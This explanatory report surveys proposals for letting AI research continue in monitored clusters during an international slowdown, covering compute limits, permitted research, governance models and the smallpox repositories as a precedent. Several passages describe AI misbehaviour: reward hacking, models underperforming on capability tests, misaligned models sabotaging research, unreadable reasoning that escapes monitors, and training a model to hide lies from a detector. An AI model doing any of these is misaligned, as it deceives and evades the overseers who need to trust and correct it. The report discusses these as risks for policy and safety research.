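# Secure research clusters and compute controls for continuing AI research under an international slowdown

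## Why would research continue during an AI slowdown?

An AI slowdown is an agreed limit on how fast AI capabilities advance. The strictest form is a halt, in which they do not advance at all. Several recent proposals would let AI research continue during a slowdown, but would confine research that is forbidden elsewhere to secure research clusters, which are monitored and protected data centres where researchers work under agreed rules. No such agreement is in force, and nobody runs such a cluster. The technology for inspecting a rival's data centre is at an early stage, and the only slowdowns so far have been voluntary ones by single companies.

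### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer sets the weights automatically by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly. Running the finished model is called inference. The most capable models of the day, called frontier models, have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Developers don't write a model's behaviour by hand, and nobody can yet determine it with certainty from the weights. Much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, starts from that difficulty.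 Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Analysts measure a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and count different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Frontier development takes thousands of chips, and ten thousand would cost a little over $300 million at that price.

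Large purchases of AI chips are hard to hide because only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories can produce them, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, since they are the size of small cities and draw the output of entire power plants. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly from sales records, though this figure comes from a calculation rather than an actual search.

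Developers can also get a better model by improving their methods, and this algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. A slowdown that limited only the number of chips would therefore weaken each year. This is why capability research, which lets AI systems do more, or do the same with less compute, is a concern even when it involves no giant training run.

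### The case for continuing

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, sees a slowdown as a way to gain time for safety work, but waiting also has downsides. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and a safe superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) might prevent those deaths. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% yearly risk that something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. On these assumptions, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for some years, though maybe not for decades. He also discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people now alive and favours a delay of a few years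 at most. Even with a starting risk of 99%, the length of delay Bostrom favours depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls.

A slowdown mostly postpones the danger if nobody learns anything about safety during it. That alone does not show that AI research has to continue, because governments could use the time to address mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues count both among the problems that need time even if alignment turns out to be easy. The case for a secure research cluster also depends on the claim that some alignment work requires capable models and a great deal of compute.

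Carlsmith thinks a slowdown should mainly make room for alignment research on actual AI systems, including research that AI systems carry out themselves, because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. Some experiments also require capable models. The AI Futures Project wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models under tight containment and observe them, and the results would be of little use if the models were far weaker than the ones people worry about. There is some evidence that AI can do alignment research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days and achieved a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. This is encouraging, but it was one problem, and one on which progress could be scored.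 It is harder to score whether a system smarter than its examiners deserves trust.

Not all alignment work needs this much compute. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan, argues that the theoretical work done at MIRI and by a few independent researchers has no use for large computers and won't for decades. Someone who expects that kind of work to solve alignment has little reason to support research clusters.

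An agreement to slow AI development might not hold indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten points to the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades until the last of them lapsed in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Carlsmith expects a ban lasting several decades to be difficult to sustain, since governments change, many actors could develop AI unsafely, and restrictions on algorithmic research are hard to verify. Cheating also limits how long a slowdown can stay effective. The AI Futures Project assumes that a state hides the untraced 1.5% of chips and calculates that its secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If time is limited, what people know when it runs out matters a great deal. Carlsmith therefore prefers a series of steps to a single long pause, with restraint at every level of capability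 and a safety standard that developers must meet before moving to the next.

### Research as the source of the danger

Scher and colleagues also want humanity to use the time to solve alignment, but they think that continued AI research would shorten that time. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller clusters, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. A jump like the transformer could bring this about with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach outside today's deep learning that needs far less compute, and an agreement built around chips would then fail. Physical security can keep a model's weights inside a data centre, but it can't stop researchers from leaving with the ideas they have learned there.

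Scher and colleagues are equally doubtful about handing alignment research to AI. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them creates the risk that the research is meant to remove. The plan also requires early systems either to be aligned already or to do useful work while misaligned, and Scher and colleagues think it would be hard to be justifiably confident of either. Carlsmith answers that even someone who expects alignment to be difficult should try to learn how to make automated researchers safe. Much of this dispute depends on whether AI can be capable enough to help while still weak enough to contain, and nobody has settled that question.

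Secrecy is a further point of contention. The critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion would restrict what researchers may publish, as governments did with radar and nuclear weapons, because someone may find and release a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits would damage the public's ability to judge safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Another participant raised a less obvious problem: if only Washington and Beijing knew of such a method, each could use it in secret, and the deal would be hard to keep stable. (The rules on permitted research are the subject of the next section.)

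### The view that no slowdown is needed

Others reject the slowdown itself. Some think the risk of losing control of AI is too speculative to justify giving up potentially considerable benefits. IFP lists economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the things at stake. It also notes that fully automating AI research might keep capabilities growing at their current rate rather than suddenly accelerate them. IFP's own proposal would apply only if particular kinds of automated research crossed a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to shift people and compute from that research to safety work and new applications, and innovation as a whole need not slow.

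A more common objection is that a slowdown would help rivals. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI, and Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts the gap at a similar six to seven months, but estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. It concludes that the United States could probably restrain its companies without losing its lead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

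In a race to build superintelligence, a country's best choice can depend on whether its rival is rushing or holding back. In an invented example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. You have reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and you may well prefer to wait. Both racing and mutual restraint can be stable, so much depends on what each government believes about the other and on whether both take the risk seriously.

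### Two detailed proposals

The fullest plan for continuing research is "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story, not a prediction. In the late 2020s, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side may audit. Existing companies continue training models there, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are at about the level of the most gifted humans. Safety at this stage depends mainly on containing and monitoring the systems, so the plan can work even if they are not trustworthy, and a very large number of them work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives around 2040, instead of the 2030 date the project gives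 for a world without a deal. Much of this summary comes from Astral Codex Ten, a sympathetic source whose author wrote some of the plan's text.

The MIRI agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, is a draft treaty for a halt that could last decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, monitor AI chips and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. The possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field with years of proven success and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. The draft therefore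 also includes something like a secure research cluster, but at the end of the halt. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, gave feedback on the draft.

### The politics of late 2026

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Kokotajlo was hardly more hopeful about Plan A. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend the right course to people who will probably not listen. Later that month, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi.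 The post also reprints a complaint from MIRI's Nate Soares that security measures would be futile against a superintelligence that improves itself.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and called for a slower pace. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, having industry and democratic governments jointly regulate the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the US and Chinese governments, which would both have to sign a treaty, did not. President Trump said no, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

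The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, and Trump has continued to oppose stronger rules. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology has some bad elements and needs watching. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement records this. Robert Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI and proposes an international standards body as a more realistic start (*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, *Foreign Affairs*, 3 December 2026, in Greek translation).

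On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with principles for US legislation. Under these principles, regulators could block dangerous training runs, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, with an exception for safety work. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). That reason counts against an American halt much more than a joint one, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, responded that slowing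 down is not enough. OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, and disclosed that it had paused work on its strongest models in September to improve their safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Anthropic's measures are the closest existing example of a slowdown in which research continues. The company has delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest while smaller research projects go on, and it now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make the weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It is also testing a rule that a record-setting model may not help make the next generation more capable until 14 days after its training, though the model may assist with safety and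 security research once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). No rival state inspects these clusters, and Amodei presents the measures as experiments that Anthropic has not committed to keeping.

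## Which research would be allowed?

A rule that permits alignment research and forbids capability research would be easy to write but very hard to apply, because one experiment often serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation from August 2026, describes most AI research as probably a mixture of the two. Companies also know far more than any regulator about their own experiments, so an official would struggle to contradict a company that called its work safety research.

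### How safety work improves capabilities

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a model do. If a team found a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model is misleading its users, developers could use it as an alarm. But the same tools might show why the model makes mistakes in long calculations, or which parts of the network contribute almost nothing. An engineer could then fix the fault or remove those parts, producing a better or cheaper model even if nobody on the team had intended to build one.

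Better reward signals have a more direct effect. In the later stages of training, developers have a model attempt tasks, then score the results and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to exploit a poor scoring method, for example by writing software that passes the tests without doing the job. Safety researchers therefore look for scores that reflect what people actually want. Developers need such scores too if they hope to train models on difficult tasks, since training only improves what the score can measure. One precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the score. It came partly out of safety research and became a standard step in making commercial chatbots.

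This overlap could grow as models improve. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided, and any success would also let developers train models on such work. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, names scalable oversight as a field where the United States and China would have to decide whether the benefit to alignment justifies the gain in capabilities.

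Even research that reduces the compute needed for monitoring can speed up AI development. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to run AI agents and 25 to run a second model that reads everything the agents do. If researchers find a way to monitor every 100 units of agents with only 5 units, the company can run 119 units of monitored agents on the same total. Those agents may well be doing AI research. Methods for making a small monitor nearly as good as a large one would probably also reduce the compute that other models need to run.

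The gain in the monitoring example is a one-off saving, whereas a much better reward signal could let models learn kinds of work they previously could not. A regulator would have to estimate this difference before anyone had run the experiment.

Capability research can make AI harder or easier to supervise. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this text for signs of bad behaviour. A company might gain an advantage by letting its models reason in a form that people can't read, which researchers call neuralese. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, each company has a reason to pursue this, even though it would reduce safety, because a competitor may do it first. A different network design might learn from fewer examples, making AI more capable, and also be easier to interpret. Officials would have to decide whether to allow it.

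### Plan S

Governments could avoid most of these judgements by stopping nearly all AI research. The AI Futures Project outlines this option alongside Plan A and calls it Plan S, for "shut it all down". The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a version in which governments ban AI research that needs a lot of compute. They could enforce the ban through declarations of compute and physical inspections, without digital access to each other's clusters. In a stricter version, all major countries ban AI research outright, computer scientists come to regard it much as biologists regard human cloning, and progress becomes at least ten times slower. One reviewer of the plan doubts that a taboo would achieve this, because the line between legitimate and forbidden work would be less clear than it is for cloning. He expects enforcement to require massive and intrusive surveillance.

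*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes passages in which the AI Futures Project suggests that the best versions of such a halt would stop development, give the world several years to plan, and then resume. The project would favour Plan S over Plan A if the agreement looked stable and if more capable models did little for safety or created too much risk, but it doubts that an agreement would be so stable. One of the plan's authors puts the chance that it collapses or loses much of its effect within five years at roughly 35–40%. If a halt ended after three years, AI would have done much less useful alignment work than under Plan A. The same author concedes that a halt is simpler to run and harder to get wrong.

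MIRI's Nate Soares prefers Plan S because he expects people who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead, as he explains in a comment reprinted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Still, he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

### The MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement resembles Plan S, but as a draft treaty it has to define what it forbids. The restrictions would at first cover certain kinds of machine-learning research, and members could extend them to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Specialised applications would stay exempt. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage to other fields but accept that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within AI.

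The draft bans research that would lead toward superintelligence or weaken verification. Because the ban depends on where the work leads, a good purpose might not exempt it. Members could probably permit a study of how an existing model works, but they would have more trouble permitting a better reward signal for general models, even if an alignment team had developed it. A technique for training strong models on consumer computers should clearly be prohibited under the draft, since it would put dangerous training out of the inspectors' reach.

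The rules would also depend on the size of an experiment. Anyone could do a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP, which takes sixteen H100s about a week. Larger runs would need approval and be monitored by inspectors, and nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist. A novel algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This would make the ban easier to enforce, but an alignment researcher with a new training method couldn't try it above 10^22 FLOP until the authorities had approved it.

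Researchers could still work with models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using these. Their draft would instead prohibit training such a model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. An alignment team could therefore examine a fairly capable model and alter it somewhat, but would have nothing much stronger to study during the halt.

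Members could change the thresholds later. The agreement's technical body would evaluate models from the monitored runs, look for algorithmic progress made despite the ban, and adjust the FLOP limits accordingly. If the same amount of compute began to produce more dangerous models, the body would probably have to lower the limits, and alignment researchers would have to run smaller experiments.

### Plan A's rising ceiling

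Plan A allows research by default. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes a passage in which the countries "agree to let each other see all the AI research". They may then agree to ban something they dislike. The standing limit is the shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate, according to Astral Codex Ten. Researchers can therefore pursue a safety project that also improves capabilities, as long as the resulting model stays below the ceiling and neither government objects to the method.

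The AI Futures Project imagines such an objection in a story set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which might let an AI learn on the job from relatively little data. The economic value would be huge. But safety cases at that point depend on studying a model before its release, and those studies are much less useful if the model can pick up new capabilities afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem with the work, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

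A critic of the plan objected that this is a contest of power, whereas an agreement is meant to settle disputes by a more predictable procedure. One of the plan's authors replied that countries would have to handle these disputes case by case, and that even this would be a significant improvement on the present. That is a fair reply, but a researcher in 2031 would still have little idea what will be legal the next year.

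The AI Futures Project also wants most of the improvement in models to come from larger training runs, because a better algorithm can spread to a secret project and nobody can undo the discovery. When methods do improve, it prefers advances that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks. It wants publicly released models to be bad at AI research.

A capability ceiling is harder to apply than a compute limit. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, which is why their draft limits FLOP. A developer under Plan A could therefore overshoot the ceiling by accident. The ceiling also doesn't limit what researchers know. If methods keep improving while governments hold the ceiling steady, the gap between the models companies are allowed to build and those they are able to build will widen.

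### Dividing the compute

In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project suggests controlling how companies divide their compute. A frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. These percentages are examples, and the project worked out all the proposals in about a week. It wrote them for US companies but also considers them promising for an international agreement.

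The customers' share reduces the compute available for research while letting companies keep earning money. Companies could abuse it by buying training data that an outside customer had produced with their models, or by training on their own records of what customers do. The project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on anything they keep from serving customers. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause, and any compute without a customer would have to sit idle. The project suggests this as a stopgap that the government could impose with little preparation. Even then, companies could stockpile data for later training, and human engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

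Suppose a company has one million H100-equivalents. It would use at least 700,000 for customers and at least 250,000 for published safety research, which leaves at most 50,000 for capability research, including training runs, experiments and the AI systems that help with the research. The project also assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 50,000 H100-equivalents (5% of the total) would. The effective amount of capability research is then 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same as if the company had to reserve 90% of its compute for customers and could use the rest freely.

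This assumption implies that five chips of safety research contribute as much to capabilities as one chip of capability research. No pilot has measured the true ratio, and it has a large effect on the result. If safety research were half as useful for capabilities as capability research, the effective total would be 175,000 H100-equivalents. If companies diverted the entire safety share to capabilities, it would be 300,000, three times what the project assumes.

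The project applied the split in its model of AI progress, starting when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. A fixed percentage gains most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability. The project considers this a serious drawback, because haste is more dangerous later and alignment research would benefit more from extra time once AI is more capable. It would ultimately prefer to limit the risk each company creates, based on safety cases, but expects such a system to take longer to prepare. The project thinks American restrictions alone could gain a year or so at most before China caught up, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

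### Publication as a substitute for judgement

The AI Futures Project would have the regulator enforce the 25% share mainly by checking whether the company has published the work, rather than by deciding which experiments are safety research. A company would have little reason to use this compute for capability research, because it would bear the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Publication would also make flagrant violations easy to notice. A company could instead meet the requirement by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits.

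Requiring safety teams to publish everything can make their research less relevant. Suppose a team wants to know whether its monitor would catch sabotage by the company's newest model. The best experiment uses the model's real code and training methods, but publishing them would also give them to competitors. The company may then prefer that the team test an older or simplified system, and the results may not hold for the newest model.

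The project's compromise is to publish all results, and all code except what auditors agree in advance can be withheld, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask independent auditors to let them withhold more in a particular case. The auditors would see the complete records and would have to ensure that the company published any progress in capabilities. This brings back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace, because auditors have to recognise a capability advance before they can insist on its release. This is still easier than classifying every experiment.

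Because the details are uncertain, the project would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the share to something like 25%. They could track capabilities with a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Companies might train their models to underperform on the tests, but the project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs that it had trained models to underperform.

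Publication may discourage capability research less than the project hopes. A company that makes a discovery can use it before its competitors have read and copied it, and that head start may be enough to justify funding the research. A critic of Plan A also points out that many of the field's advances came from people who gave them away. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Rival states and secret projects could also use anything that researchers publish. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which considers publishing nearly all AI research, warns that companies may avoid safety studies that could make them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour.

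The project describes one alternative as competitive with its own proposal. Companies would keep their safety research private, while auditors verified that it was safety research and estimated how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models. Regulators would then adjust the safety share to account for that gain. Safety teams could work on the company's real systems, but the scheme would depend on auditors being able to tell safety research from other research, a judgment the publication rule is designed to avoid.

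### Only older models for AI research

Another of the project's proposals would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research, without limiting the amount of research. This would be much stricter than the 14-day waiting period Anthropic is testing or the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed for legislation.

In the AI Futures Project's modelling, this rule allows faster progress than the compute split at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. This is plausible because an older assistant slows research only a little while people do most of the work, but once AI does most of it, the pace depends heavily on how good the permitted models are. The rule also has more effect when progress is fast. If models gain one point a month on some scale, a nine-month-old model is nine points behind the newest, but if they gain five,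 it is 45 points behind. People who doubt that AI will rapidly accelerate its own development can therefore support the rule without expecting it to slow research much.

A capable but misaligned model could sabotage the research it takes part in, or shape its successor to share its goals. The nine-month rule delays when a model with those abilities gets the chance. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give the rest of society more time to respond.

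Auditors would have to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. The project thinks this is feasible with some practice. A model that rewrites training code is an easy case, but one that repairs a general software tool the training team also uses is harder. The rule would also need to define when training ends, because developers often keep adjusting a model after its release. Regulators could instead set a maximum capability score for the models that assist research. The project considers this more complicated and thinks a fixed maximum would be feasible in the United States alone only if it were fairly high.

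The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but safety and capability research overlap, so a company could describe capability work as safety work in order to use its newest model. Without exemptions, safety researchers would also have to rely on older assistants. One possible solution is to combine the rule with the published safety share and forbid safety research on the rest of the company's compute. The newest models could then help with safety research only where the company had to publish the results.

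IFP's proposal is the most permissive, because companies could continue as before until a particular kind of automated research crossed its danger threshold. Regulators would still have to decide which automated research is dangerous and which makes models safer, and an AI system that designs better reward signals could belong in both groups.

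## Who would run the clusters, decide on new steps and see the results?

Under any rules on permitted research, someone has to own the chips, let researchers in, approve experiments and keep the model weights. Some proposals would leave most of this to today's AI companies and have rival governments audit them. Others would create a single international laboratory, or let each country run its own projects under common rules.

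### Companies in jointly audited data centres

Astral Codex Ten calls Plan A's licensed data centres "whitesites". The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes each research site as a campus where several companies own and operate neighbouring data centres. American and Chinese auditors use their own monitoring devices to make sure that every company's machines log what they do. Finished models go to separate data centres that serve customers. AI systems that help with AI research stay on the campus, because they need direct access to its chips and because the AI Futures Project considers AI research the riskiest use of AI.

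The companies would have to share the campus with outsiders. Anyone, including members of the public, could buy computing time there and get the same access to frontier development as a company's own researchers. They could run experiments on a half-trained model, follow its error during training or ask an AI to do the analysis. The weights would sit in a closed database that programs could use but nobody could view, not even the people who trained the model.

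The supplement describes no committee that approves individual experiments, so researchers could presumably run an experiment unless a regulator had banned its method. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, the plan is for each country to regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, while everyone else can verify what they are doing.

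This arrangement keeps experienced teams together and needs no new laboratory. But both governments would have to open their best AI research to a rival's auditors. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control, because a consortium would expose sensitive research, constrain military development and weaken the Party's hold.

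### One international laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to a group of governments that fund it together. Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a shared laboratory for safety research, while others want one where governments would build the most capable models. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a laboratory of the second kind, the Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.) The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

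Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* develops a similar idea in more detail and includes a draft treaty. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly owned communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member. Members would need the project's approval for any outside training run above 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times the MIRI agreement's cap.

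The project would have its own data centres, half in the United States and half in other founding countries. It would own the models but hire one or more companies to develop them, and these companies would presumably choose the researchers. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights. Forethought suggests secret sharing, in which a set number of holders must combine their parts to recover the whole.

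Members would vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would have 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and all countries in good standing 10%. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Choosing a contractor, constraining the AI's values, deploying a model or releasing its weights would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five allies. If every share carried a vote, the founders would have 67%, just over the threshold, so the other members together could not block them.

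Individual training runs are not on the list of major decisions. Members would adopt a safety policy for development by a two-thirds vote, and the United States could apparently approve any run that complied with it.

One of Forethought's main reasons for wanting a monopoly is that it could slow down at a dangerous moment, even for months at a time, without a competitor overtaking it. Since writing the proposal, the author has become more hesitant and worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. A further weakness, for a slowdown between rivals, is that China would have little influence over a project that can outvote it on everything, and might well see the project as an American attempt to win the race.

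### National projects under common rules

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes starting with national regulation. Companies would keep their chips and weights but tell their government about large training runs in advance. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually the regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects civilian nuclear sites, would check that national rules met a common standard. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit development above a compute threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable.

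A government could also take over frontier development. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make such a project safer in the United States, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. The president might be able to reserve the necessary compute under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence, although lawyers dispute how far these powers go. The state would then control the chips, the weights and access to the laboratory. Congress would authorise a board of technical experts to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.

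The United States and China could each run a project like this. Their governments would probably accept that more readily than foreign auditors on a shared campus, but a board in Washington would have no authority over a training run in China. So the two countries would have to agree on what each board may approve and find a way to check that the boards comply.

### Following one experiment

Suppose a university team has built a lie detector for AI, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags deception. The team wants to know whether the detector still works after further training teaches a frontier model to hide its lies. Any regulator would find it difficult to decide whether to allow this experiment, because it is clearly safety research but produces a deliberately deceptive model.

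At a Plan A site, the team would buy computing time and send in its code. Its dealings with the cluster would go into a public record, so regulators and competitors could notice the experiment immediately. The team could start if neither government had banned this kind of training. The altered weights would stay in the closed database, while the code, the prompts and the model's written reasoning would go into a second database, where anyone can request information. To send out its results, the team would bid at auction for part of the outgoing connection, which the plan limits to about one megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day, to make the weights harder to steal. Everything that leaves also goes into a free public archive, so other researchers could soon repeat the experiment, but anyone could also read how to train a model to deceive.

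In Forethought's project, the team would probably need an arrangement with the contractor before accessing the model. The project would own the results, so it would presumably decide whether the team could publish them.

In the national project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, one of the internal safety teams would probably run the experiment, and the board would have to approve it if the retraining counted as a new model. The public might never hear about the experiment, but signs of a dangerous capability would go to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and a separate team that monitors risk. For urgent cases, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert top officials to threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half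 hours to less than one hour. A researcher who thought the leadership was ignoring a result could use a formal dissent channel and have someone else present the case anonymously.

### The smallpox repositories

Two rival states, the United States and Russia, already do dangerous research under international review, using the smallpox virus. In 1978, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham caught the disease and died. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but some laboratories still had the virus. Laboratories gradually destroyed their samples or gave them up, and by 1984 only two official collections remained, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other in Moscow. Russia moved the Moscow collection to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, in 1994.

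Each government owns its laboratory, employs the staff and guards the samples. Scientists who want to use live virus submit a proposal to a WHO advisory committee, which considers whether the work is essential for public health. WHO teams inspect both sites roughly every two years and publish their reports. No other laboratory may have more than a fifth of the virus's genome. The World Health Assembly, where all WHO members vote, decides whether to keep the virus at all. In 1996 it resolved that the two countries should destroy their stocks in 1999, but it has repeatedly postponed this to allow more research. One benefit of that research has been tecovirimat, a smallpox drug tested against the live virus and approved by American regulators in 2018.

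This arrangement is much like a secure research cluster, since the two sites may do work that is forbidden elsewhere, for a limited purpose and under outside review. But inspecting the official sites did not prevent secret work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later described how the Soviet Union had produced smallpox by the ton for weapons while Moscow housed one of the official collections. In 2014, workers near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, some of which still contained live virus. The United States also gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, which inspects the American laboratory.

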